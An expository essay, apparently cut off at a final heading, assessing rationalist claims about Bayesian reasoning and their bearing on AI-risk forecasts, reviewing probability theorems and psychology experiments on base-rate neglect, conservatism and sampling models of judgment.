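# Whether reasoning works as rationalists assume, and how far their methods can be trusted about AI

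## What the rationalist community claims about reasoning

The rationalist community is a loose movement of writers, programmers and researchers that formed in the late 2000s around a handful of blogs, above all LessWrong. Its members try to reason better than people ordinarily do. They take their standards for good reasoning from probability theory, and they learn which errors to avoid from the psychology of cognitive bias. Many of them believe that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. They share little but the name with the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz.

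Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote the rationalist community's founding texts. Between 2006 and 2009 he published a long series of essays called the Sequences, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 and LessWrong in March 2009, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the overlapping effective altruism movement. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), an insider's account of the rationalist community's stranger offshoots, credits the essays with drawing the community together. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex later widened the audience. Since 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley has taught rationalist techniques in workshops.

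Yudkowsky worked on AI before he turned to rationality. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later worked on how to keep a self-improving machine friendly to people. Few others took an interest. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009) he recalls that after "years of bogging down" he turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He hoped that readers who had learned the basics of probability and bias would be able to follow arguments about AI that sounded absurd to everyone else.

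The theory of reasoning therefore had a practical purpose from the beginning, and the conclusions that rest on it have grown starker. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that further AI development leads by default to human extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No machine of the kind they describe exists yet, so nobody can check the claim against an example, and judging how much weight it deserves requires examining the method behind it.

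### Bayes's rule

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something. Bayes's rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, fixes how a credence should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the credence in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the credence after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true.

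*Lesson plan*, a script for teaching the rule to a class, uses the example of a woman who gets a mammogram. In her cohort, 1% of women have breast cancer. The test is positive for 90% of women who have cancer and 9% of those who don't. Her test is positive. The script warns the teacher that most of the class will put her chance of cancer at about 91%.

Her prior odds are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable with cancer as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting women gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 others, 891 also test positive. So 90 of the 981 women who test positive have cancer. The popular answer of 91% is instead the share of healthy women who test negative.

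The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Suppose she takes a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's. Another positive result moves the odds from 10 to 99 up to 100 to 99, just over 50%. If the two tests tend to err together, the same multiplication counts one piece of evidence twice, and the arithmetic doesn't show the mistake.

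Statisticians of every school accept this calculation, because the 1% comes from counting women. They disagree when there is nothing to count. A frequentist, who defines probability as frequency in repeated trials, will not assign a probability to some future machine turning against its makers, but a Bayesian will. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), Yudkowsky says that a person who gives a probability of 98% should be able to answer a hundred equally hard, independent questions and get about two wrong. Making too few errors is also a fault, so someone who says 98% a thousand times and is surprised only five times should have said 99.5%. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and frequencies.

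### Two arguments for obeying probability theory

A feeling of confidence need not behave like a frequency, and rationalists lean on two classic arguments that it should.

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s developed the Dutch book argument, which treats a credence as a price. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and will sell such a ticket for the same amount. If this person also has credence 0.6 in no rain, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences are 0.4, the bookmaker buys the two tickets for 80 cents and collects $1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the two prices add up to $1. When A and B cannot both happen, similar sets of bets guarantee a loss to anyone whose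 credence in "A or B" differs from the sum of their credences in A and in B. Conversely, no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to a person whose credences obey the rules of probability.

These bets all take place at one moment. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of mind, which can be illustrated with the mammogram example. Before the test result comes in, the woman's figures imply that 9 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if she has cancer, with the sale void if the test is negative. Suppose she plans to raise her probability of cancer to 91% after a positive result, and a bookmaker knows it. The bookmaker buys the ticket from her for 9 cents and, if the test is positive, sells it back to her for 91 cents, so she loses 82 cents. To profit from a negative test as well, the bookmaker also sells her a ticket for 5 cents that pays 50 cents if the test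 is positive, which is also a fair price by her figures. She now loses 5 cents if the test is negative. If it is positive, she gains 45 cents on the second ticket but still loses 37 cents overall. If she had planned to move to 9%, as Bayes's rule requires, the bookmaker could not have set up bets that she was certain to lose money on.

People can refuse to bet, or ask a higher price to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. Defenders of the betting argument reply that the bets only expose an inconsistency, since the person has put two prices on the same thing. That seems right, but beliefs can be consistent and still be badly wrong. If someone has credence 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese and 0.01 that it is not, a bookmaker has no way to guarantee a profit from them, because the two credences add up to 1.

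In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked, without relying on bets, what a numerical scale of plausibility must be like to agree with logic. His assumptions were roughly as follows. The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A assuming B is true. If there are two ways to work out the same plausibility, they must agree.

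Most of the work comes from that last condition. One can build up "A and B and C" by joining A to B first or B to C first. If F is the function that combines two plausibilities, then

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Under some smoothness conditions, for any function F that satisfies this equation, one can relabel the scale so that F(x, y) becomes x times y. With another suitable relabelling, the assumption about "not A" makes the values of A and "not A" add up to 1. These are the rules of probability. Bayes's rule follows directly, because "A and B" must have the same value whether one starts from A or from B.

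E. T. Jaynes, another physicist, built a textbook on this theorem, and Yudkowsky took much of his outlook from Jaynes. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025), a critical essay on LessWrong, points out that Cox's original version does not even cover the roll of a fair die. It also objects that both arguments concern perfect coherence, meaning full obedience to the rules, and guarantee nothing to a reasoner who only comes close. That objection is too strong for the rain tickets, where someone with credences of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain loses 2 cents, while someone with 0.6 in each loses 20. It has more force for a person with thousands of connected beliefs, because fixing one inconsistency can create another.

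The essay's deeper objection is that coherence is an odd first requirement for a reasoner. It would make more sense to ask first that a reasoner approach the truth as data accumulate, and that things given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, but coherence guarantees neither. The author rates a third result, the complete class theorem, more highly. It shows that, under suitable conditions, every decision procedure that no rival beats across the board is a Bayesian procedure for some prior, or a limiting case of one. But the theorem allows any prior, so a rule that ignores the data and always answers 7 can pass this test, since no rival does better when the truth is 7.

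### Five claims

Rationalist writing moves easily from these theorems to advice on how to think, and from that advice to predictions about AI. These steps involve at least five claims, and critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they have different ones in mind.

1. Probability theory is the ideal of reasoning.
2. Human thought succeeds so far as it approximates that ideal.
3. People can train themselves to come closer to it.
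4. People who reason this way can reach truths faster than ordinary science does.
5. Such reasoning can settle questions about future AI before there is direct evidence.

Theorems support the claim about ideal reasoning, and no experiment on human beings could refute it. The arguments that can weaken it are also theoretical. They concern whether real questions come in the form of statements that can have probabilities, where the hypotheses come from, and what makes one prior better than another.

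Yudkowsky's *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008) makes a claim about minds, that thought succeeds by approximating the Bayesian ideal. Its argument comes from physics. A mind that reaches true beliefs has brought itself into line with the world, and the second law of thermodynamics does not allow that to happen on its own, so the mind must contain a process that is at least vaguely Bayesian. In this form the claim is hard to deny but not very informative, since a thermometer satisfies it. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that one can find a Bayesian description of nearly any algorithm, including absurdly bad ones. The more interesting version, that people do well when their updates resemble Bayes's rule and badly when they do not, can be tested. Experiments on how people revise their beliefs bear on it, as do studies of what people accomplish by giving each other reasons, which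 they do without multiplying odds.

Training was part of the rationalist programme from the start. The LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* summarises one of Yudkowsky's first essays, *The Martial Art of Rationality* (2006), in one line: "Rationality is a technique to be trained." To assess this claim, one can compare trained people with untrained ones, look at who does well in forecasting tournaments, and examine how the community's own members have fared.

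Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that a good Bayesian need not wait for the experiments that science as an institution demands, and he cites Einstein's success as an example. The history of science is a good place to test this claim, as long as the test also counts people who were confident before the evidence came in and turned out to be wrong.

Even a method that had reached the right answer in physics before experiments confirmed it might fail on AI. Physicists eventually got their answer and could learn from it which habits of thought had worked. Two kinds of evidence bear on the AI claim: how earlier forecasts about AI have compared with events, and how much careful people still disagree about the chance of catastrophe after hearing one another's arguments.

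A reader can accept the claim about the ideal without accepting the others, as many philosophers do. Someone who rejects all five claims can still fear advanced AI because of how existing systems behave in tests.

### Strong and weak Bayesianism

In June 2017, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist distinguished weak from strong Bayesianism. Weak Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. Strong Bayesianism is the view that they are the one correct way to do science and inductive inference in general, the "aspirin in willow bark" that makes other methods work when they do. He thought the weak view might well be true, but he attributed the strong view to Jaynes and Yudkowsky and thought it was plainly false.

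Most people now meet the distinction in Richard Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), which quotes it but changes it slightly. Ngo, an AI researcher, argues against the position that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should inform how we think about less capable agents, including humans and AI systems. Nostalgebraist's version is mainly about why good thinking works, which is the second of the five claims. Ngo's version combines the first claim with the advice to look to the ideal for guidance. His version matters most for the rationalists' method, because a person can believe that probability theory is the ideal and still deny that thinking about it helps anybody.

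### A law and a tool

Some LessWrong readers called strong Bayesianism a straw man, and they could cite Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). The essay responds to David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, who had complained for years that Bayesianism was empty as a philosophy but that its followers promoted it as the answer to everything. Alexander had already defended it as a genuine theory of knowledge in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* (2013). Yudkowsky thought Chapman took "the Bayesian update is optimal" as an instruction to carry out Bayesian updates on every occasion, whereas Yudkowsky meant it as a law that is true whether or not anyone can use it.

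Yudkowsky illustrates this with a maze. Any maze with a way through has a shortest path, regardless of who walks it. But a walker with a poor memory should keep one hand on the left wall and follow it to the exit. Even if the maze's owner truthfully points out a right turn on the shortest path, the walker should refuse it, because leaving the wall even once can mean circling an island of walls for ever. Knowing that a shortest path exists is still useful, because it shows that there is room for improvement and might prompt someone to write a mapping app. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Carnot cycle, which sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines even though no one can build an engine that reaches it.

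This answers many criticisms. People cannot compute Bayesian updates, working statisticians use other methods, and calculating odds during a tennis match would be silly, but none of this contradicts the claim about the ideal.

Ngo's argument still holds despite this, because he asks whether the ideal is even the same kind of thing as thinking. He imagines a machine that is just an enormous lookup table, listing the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over a million years. It would behave perfectly, but we would learn nothing about intelligence from it, since it does no reasoning. He argues that an ideal Bayesian is much like this machine. It must hold every way the universe could be as a hypothesis and work out how each one unfolds.

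Ngo then invents a literal-minded student who tries to come closer to this ideal. She proposes to take seriously the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving her, to calculate her credences to more decimal places, and to stop testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from doing so. Her Bayesian teacher talks her out of each proposal by appealing to common sense. Ngo concludes that the teacher's good judgment comes from common sense rather than from Bayesianism. He keeps several of the habits, such as starting from base rates and grading probabilities against outcomes, but wants each to be justified on its own merits. Yudkowsky's maze supports Ngo here more than Yudkowsky seems to notice, because a walker who copies one turn of the ideal route can end up worse off than one who ignores the route.

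The ideal can still help people find faults. One commenter under Ngo's essay describes a spelling and grammar checker at a large company, whose code amounted to a prior multiplied by evidence, though nobody there knew it any longer. Two exponents that should have been equal differed because engineers had fitted them to data. The mismatch led the commenter to discover that part of the test set had leaked into the training set. The checker improved once the evaluation was fixed and the exponents were held equal. This anecdote is one example of thinking in laws working, on a problem with a clear formula and plenty of data.

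The comparison with Carnot is shakier. Under Yudkowsky's law, no way of updating has a higher expected score than the Bayesian one, but that expectation is calculated from the reasoner's own prior. As *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* points out, a coherent Bayesian with a bad prior can issue 95% intervals that contain the truth 1% of the time. Some frequentist methods guarantee the stated rate under much weaker assumptions. They don't break Yudkowsky's law, because they are designed to meet a different standard. But an engineer might reasonably care more about that standard, and heat engines have no comparable competing standard.

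Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a sympathetic account of the everyday practice, which he calls the "Bayesian mindset". In one example, he considers paying $10 for travel insurance. He puts the chance of using it at 1% and the refund at $500, so the policy is worth $5 to him and he declines. He likes the method mainly because it separates probabilities from values. He quotes a debate in the House of Representatives in which one side speaks of families in need and the other of the wages of future generations. A listener cannot tell whether they disagree about what the spending would do or about whom to help. If each side had to state its probabilities, the listener could tell, and could check later whose predictions had been better.

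Karnofsky grants that people violate the theorems' conditions all the time but thinks this may not matter much. He recommends the mindset mainly for decisions that are important, aim to help others, and get little guidance from ordinary rules of thumb. Decisions about advanced AI fit that description well, but they are less suited to another part of his account, in which a person tracks the accuracy of his probabilities over the years and learns which hunches to trust.

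## Whether people update their beliefs as Bayes's rule says

Psychologists began comparing people with Bayes's rule in the 1960s, often using bags of poker chips. In one version, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The subject then estimates the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

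Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. People typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8, although 0.7 would be the right answer after a single red chip.

Ward Edwards, who led much of this research, called the pattern conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he reported that people revise their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes's rule requires, but by too little. He estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) had found that the degree of conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities or on how many data their subjects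 saw, but that subjects were less conservative when each datum was weaker evidence.

Later researchers have measured the shortfall with an equation:

log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

For a perfect Bayesian, a and b both equal 1. An answer of 0.8 to the chip problem gives a value of about 0.4 for a, and 0.7 gives 0.25. In experiments of this kind, a and b both tend to be below 1.

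Edwards thought that people understood what each chip meant but could not combine the evidence from several chips. He therefore proposed that, in work such as military intelligence, people should judge the strength of each piece of evidence and a computer should do the multiplying. Another explanation is that people are used to evidence outside the laboratory, which is seldom independent. Two newspapers may have relied on the same informant, so a reader is right to discount the second report. This habit gives the wrong answer with the chips, but the experiment doesn't show that it is a bad habit elsewhere.

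### Base rates and Linda

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky disagreed that people were conservative Bayesians. They wrote in 1972 that a person evaluating evidence "is not Bayesian at all". They argued that people often judge probability by how closely a case resembles a typical member of a category, and overlook how common the category is.

In a study they published the following year, subjects read short personality sketches of men drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Half learned that the group contained 30 engineers, and half that it contained 70. Because both halves read the same sketches, their odds that a man was an engineer should have differed by a factor of (7/3)², about 5.4. The average answers were 50% and 55%, whose odds differ by a factor of only 1.2. Subjects with no sketch used the proportions correctly.

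Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. It corresponds to a low value of b in the equation above, whereas conservatism corresponds to a low value of a. Someone who discounts the evidence moves too little from the prior, while someone who forgets the prior can move much too far, so no single correction, such as "update more", would help with both.

People make the most dramatic errors on problems about medical tests, such as mammograms. *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a version with a rarer disease, where the right answer is about 2% and the most common wrong answer is 95%. In one replication, only 12% of subjects got it right. Such problems may make the error seem more general than it is. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* points out that most experiments have combined very rare conditions with very accurate tests, a combination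 in which ignoring the base rate causes the largest errors.

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, from 1983, concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

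Some critics reply that the students understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, as they might in conversation. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) had warned that an apparent error can come from a misunderstood question. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded a problem about heart attacks to ask how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage did, the share of people who made the mistake fell from 65% to 25%.

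The conversational reply can't explain the result of another of their experiments. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and a different group estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. The average estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Each person saw only one question, so nobody could have interpreted it in light of the other. Carelessness isn't the main cause of the fallacy either. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, pooled studies with 3,276 participants and found that paying for correct answers reduces the fallacy only a little.

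### Counts instead of percentages

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that many of these failures came from how experimenters presented the numbers. People have always learned about risks by encountering cases one at a time, and percentages are a recent invention. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore restated problems in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, grouped as a person would encounter them.

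The mammogram example uses counts of this kind, out of 10,000 women. When the same problem is given in percentages, people have to multiply each test rate by the share of women it applies to. The counts already include that step, because the 90 women with cancer and a positive test are counted out of all 10,000.

In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's main experiment, the share of correct solutions rose from 16% with probabilities to 46% with natural frequencies. Later studies have confirmed the improvement but found much lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs's (2016) meta-analysis of twenty years of research, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, found 4% correct answers with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Weber and colleagues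 found that many of the unsuccessful solvers had turned the counts back into probabilities.

*Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, compares the two main explanations of why the counts help. One is that evolution equipped people to process natural frequencies automatically. The other is that the counts make it easier to see which group lies inside which, so people need less deliberate reasoning. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found among 342 students that the benefit went mainly to the most numerate. That fits better with deliberate reasoning than with an automatic process, which should hardly depend on skill with numbers.

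### Good Bayesians outside the puzzle book

Other psychologists doubt that puzzles with stated numbers can reveal much about ordinary thought. In *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (2009), Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater accept that people are bad at calculating with probabilities but argue that everyday reasoning still follows Bayesian patterns. They compare the mind to the retina, which transforms images in mathematically complex ways, although having a retina doesn't make people good at the mathematics.

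Their best-known example is a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A and 2, or only A.

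Oaksford and Chater suggest that people treat the rule about the cards like a rule about the world and look for the most informative evidence. Suppose a doctor suspects that everyone who ate the oysters at a wedding fell ill. A tenth of the guests ate oysters and a fifth are ill. If the doctor is right, half of the ill guests ate oysters and none of the healthy ones did. If oysters had nothing to do with the illness, a tenth of each group ate them. When the two hypotheses start out equally probable, asking an ill guest about oysters yields nearly three times as much information on average as asking a healthy one. The ill guest corresponds to the 2 and the healthy guest to the 7, so the common choice of the 2 begins to look sensible.

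This result depends on oyster-eating and illness both being uncommon. Oaksford and Chater defend that assumption by arguing that most categories in ordinary language apply to few things. They also stress that this kind of analysis identifies the problem people are solving but not how they solve it.

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) tested the approach on quantities whose real distributions they could look up. They asked 350 undergraduates, in two groups, to make predictions from a single fact. The questions included how much a film would take in total if it had taken $10 million so far, how long an 18-year-old man would live, and how long a cake needed in the oven altogether if it had been there for 35 minutes. Each student answered one version of each question and was told not to do complicated calculations.

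The Bayesian answer varies with the prior. Lifespans cluster around an average of about 75 years, so 75 is a good guess for any young man, and a man who has already reached 75 should get a few years more. Film takings have no such typical value, since most films earn little and a few earn fortunes. For them the best rule is to multiply. Suppose the prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ), and one is equally likely to hear about a film at any stage of its earnings. Then the probability that a film which has taken t so far will end above x is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the middle estimate:

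x = 2^(1/γ) × t

The best rule for predicting a real film's total earnings is to multiply its earnings so far by about 1.5, so $40 million suggests a total of $60 million. For the length of a pharaoh's reign, the best rule is to add a fixed number of years to the reign so far.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for lifespans, film takings, film lengths, poems and the terms of members of Congress. They were also close for cakes, which follow no simple distribution. For pharaohs, the students' guesses followed the right kind of rule but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. A Bayesian who believed this would add about 12 years to the reign so far, while one using the historical record would add between 6 and 7. With the mistaken belief as the prior, the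 model closely matched the students' predictions.

### Two remembered cases

Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei noticed in 2008 that each student had answered each question only once, so the match with Bayes's rule appeared only in the medians of many people's answers. They proposed a much simpler model, in which each person remembers only a few cases, perhaps two, discards any smaller than the current figure, and answers with the smallest of the rest. Someone who has to predict the lifespan of a 50-year-old, and remembers deaths at 40, 80 and 84, would discard 40 and answer 80. If every remembered case is too small, the person adds a fixed percentage to the current figure.

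Someone who remembers only a few cases doesn't know how lifespans or film takings vary. But different people remember different cases, so their combined memories approximate the distribution. In simulations where each person had only two memories, the median predictions fitted Griffiths and Tenenbaum's data even more closely than the Bayesian model did. The near-optimal predictions might therefore appear only when many people's answers are combined.

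To tell the explanations apart, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (*The Wisdom of Individuals*, 2009) asked each of 35 people 20 questions about each of eight quantities. After the first question on a quantity, a computer picked the next starting figure at random between zero and the person's last answer. For example, if someone had just predicted that a film would take $60 million in total, the next question might be about a film that had taken $22 million so far.

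The two theories predict different results from this procedure. A person with two fixed memories soon gets stuck, because once the starting figures fall below the smaller memory, the answer is always that memory. If a Bayesian answers by drawing at random from the posterior, the distribution of answers over many rounds approaches the prior, whatever the first question was.

People's answers did not settle on a constant. The Bayesian model also matched the overall spread of their answers better than the two-memory model did for four of the six quantities that could be checked, and much better for film takings. The two-memory model did slightly better on poems and lifespans. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people consult the same two cases every time, but not against the idea that they recall a few new cases for each question. The Bayesian model assumed something similar,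 since each of its answers was a random draw.

### The charge that Bayesian models can fit anything

Answering 0.75 to Edwards's chip problem is a mistake if the bags are split 70 to 30, but it follows Bayes's rule for someone who thinks they are split 57 to 43. A theorist who can choose the likelihoods or the priors after seeing the answer can therefore make nearly anyone look rational.

Several critics have faulted how Bayesian psychologists build and test their models. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised a "Bayesian fundamentalism" that explained behaviour as rational without measuring the environment people had adapted to or the mental mechanisms behind it. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many of the models just-so stories and said researchers seldom checked whether a simpler non-Bayesian model would fit equally well. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2013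 that researchers favoured tasks on which people do well, and that the assumed link between a posterior and a person's answer changed from study to study. One paper assumes that people report the most probable hypothesis, while another assumes that they choose each hypothesis in proportion to its probability.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied in 2012 that critics had misunderstood the purpose of Bayesian models, which is to generate testable hypotheses about what people know and assume. They said that using such a model seldom amounts to claiming that people are optimal. They counted the 2006 study of everyday predictions among the rare exceptions and agreed that a claim of optimality needs strong independent constraints. In a 2015 reply to Marcus and Davis, Noah Goodman and colleagues also argued that the value of probabilistic models doesn't depend on whether people are optimal,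 and they defended their rules for turning posteriors into answers as principled.

The replies succeed for only some of the work, and the 2006 study includes cases where they succeed and cases where they don't. For films and lifespans, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from public records, so the model could have failed. For pharaohs' reigns, they measured the mistaken prior by asking different students. But nobody knew the true distribution of telephone hold times, so they chose the prior that best fitted the answers. The good fit in that case is no evidence that people are Bayesian, though it may show what they believe about waiting.

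The defence also weakens this research as support for strong Bayesianism. If the models are only a way of stating hypotheses about the mind, their success doesn't show that the mind works well because it is Bayesian.

### A mind that draws a few samples

Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater have suggested how the same brain could do well on the cake question and badly on the Linda question. They propose that it brings examples to mind, from memory or imagination, and uses them to judge how likely something is, without ever calculating probabilities. Relying on only a few examples produces many of the errors that Kahneman and Tversky found, although the judgments would agree with probability theory if the number of examples were infinite.

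Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, work this out for someone at a village fair who wonders whether a throw will knock a coconut off its stick. The person recalls or imagines some throws and counts the successes. If there is only one imagined throw and it succeeds, the raw frequency is 100%, which is absurdly confident. A sensible person would temper such a small sample with a general expectation that most things are uncertain. With S successes in N imagined throws, the tempered estimate is

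(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β measures the strength of that expectation. If β is 1, a single success gives an estimate of two thirds.

This formula pulls every estimate towards one half, and pulls harder when the sample is small. Suppose the true posterior is 0.97, as in the chip problem, and β is 1. Two samples then give an average answer of 0.73, and four give 0.81, close to what Edwards's subjects said. This example extends the idea of Zhu and colleagues, who concentrate on simple estimates rather than combining evidence, but it shows how conservatism can arise without reluctance to change one's mind.

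The formula can also produce the error in the Linda problem. Suppose someone puts the chance that Linda is a bank teller at 5% and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller at 4%, but imagines ten examples of the first description and only five of the second, which is more complicated. With β again at 1, the average estimates are 12.5% for bank teller and 17% for feminist bank teller. The ease of finding examples also matters. "Ing" brings more words to mind than a lone "n" in sixth place because it is a better prompt for searching memory.

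The Dutch book argument puts coherence first, whereas a sampler in this theory gives up some coherence to gain accuracy. Even so, more coherent judgments tend to be more accurate. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, which has run many of the tests of this idea, compared how novices, occasional players and experts judged poker probabilities. The more coherent groups and individuals were also more accurate, as expected if they differed in how many samples they drew.

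A sharper test measures how much a person's answers to the same question vary between occasions. If the answers come from small samples, they should vary most for events with a probability near 50% and least for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. For an average answer m, the variance should rise linearly with m(1 − m), with a slope of 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The Warwick group analysed data that fit this pattern and imply that N is small.

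In 2026, Spicer and colleagues reported that the outcomes people generate when they think about gambles are biased and that each one depends on those before it, whereas the formula for the coconut throws assumes independent samples. When each sample resembles the last, ten of them can carry less information than three independent ones, so a person may think for longer and gain confidence without learning much. The group has developed a version of the sampler in which successive samples are related. It explains more of the data, but it also gives the theorist more to adjust.

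### The cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that people stop sampling so soon, even if more samples would make them more accurate, because thinking takes time and effort. In their approach, resource rationality, the theorist looks for the best use of a limited mind. The theorist states the problem a person faces, lists the mental procedures the person might use, and specifies how much time and effort each takes. The theorist then predicts that people will use the procedure with the highest expected benefit after subtracting for time and effort. If the data don't fit the prediction, the theorist revises the assumptions and tries again.

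A crude procedure can be the best one once the effort of thinking is counted. Suppose a light flashes on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30% of the time, and a player must guess the side of each flash. Always guessing left is correct 70% of the time. Most people instead guess left on about 70% of trials, which makes them correct only 58% of the time. They behave as if they recalled one past flash and copied it. Someone who recalled three flashes and followed the majority would be correct 61% of the time, and someone who recalled five would be correct 63% of the time. If the effort of recalling another flash outweighs a gain of about two percentage points in accuracy, it is best to recall one flash and copy it.

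The theory correctly predicts that people do better when more is at stake. Zhu and colleagues note that players choose the more frequent side more often when rewards are higher. Lieder and colleagues found a similar effect in anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number one has just considered. People moved further from the anchor when errors carried a high penalty, and less far when taking more time did.

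Other results have fit the theories less well. In two experiments with 200 adults, the Warwick group found that estimates moved toward distant anchor numbers and away from nearby ones, and none of the leading theories of anchoring explains both effects. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman proposed in *Where do hypotheses come from?* that people sample only some of the possible hypotheses, but they confirmed only some of their model's predictions about time pressure and mental load.

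The objection about flexible models applies here too. Hardly anyone has measured how much time or effort it takes to bring one more example to mind, and a theorist who can choose that amount after seeing the results can make almost any shortcut look optimal. Predictions about what happens when the stakes or the deadline change are less open to this objection, because an experimenter can set both in advance.

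### Prediction, process and ideal

A model can predict what people do without describing how they do it. Full Bayesian calculation, a crowd of people who each remember two films, and random draws from a posterior all give similar median predictions of film takings. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's results therefore support the idea that good everyday predictions resemble Bayesian ones, but they don't show that the students weighed up hypotheses or would have done better if they had tried to.

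People's failure to follow Bayes's rule doesn't refute it as an ideal, just as mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. Kahneman and Tversky themselves relied on probability theory to identify the errors. The experiments are more relevant to the rationalists' practical advice, such as writing down the odds. Edwards's chip experiment supports that advice best, because people judged single pieces of evidence well but combined them badly, and anyone can do the combining on paper. But the subjects knew exactly what both bags contained, and the draws were independent. Arguments about future technology usually meet neither condition.

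The students' unaided judgments were best where they had met many examples, as with films and cakes. For pharaohs' reigns, they had to extrapolate from something more familiar, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspect they started from modern monarchs and adjusted too little. They still got the general shape of the distribution right, because kings' reigns end for much the same reasons everywhere. Someone predicting what machines more capable than people will do must also extrapolate from familiar cases, but has less reason to expect those cases to give the right distribution shape.

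## What giving reasons does, alone and in groups

The students who predicted film takings and baking times gave only numbers, and few could have explained how they arrived at them. Rationalists writing about AI set out premises, draw conclusions from them and answer objections. How far to trust those conclusions depends on how well people handle explicit reasons, which psychologists have studied separately. People often handle them badly alone and better when somebody argues back.

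*Why do humans reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, argues that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's attempts at persuasion. According to this argumentative theory, any help reasoning gives a solitary person in forming true beliefs is a secondary benefit. Mercier and Sperber expanded the theory in their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*.

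### How the argumentative theory works

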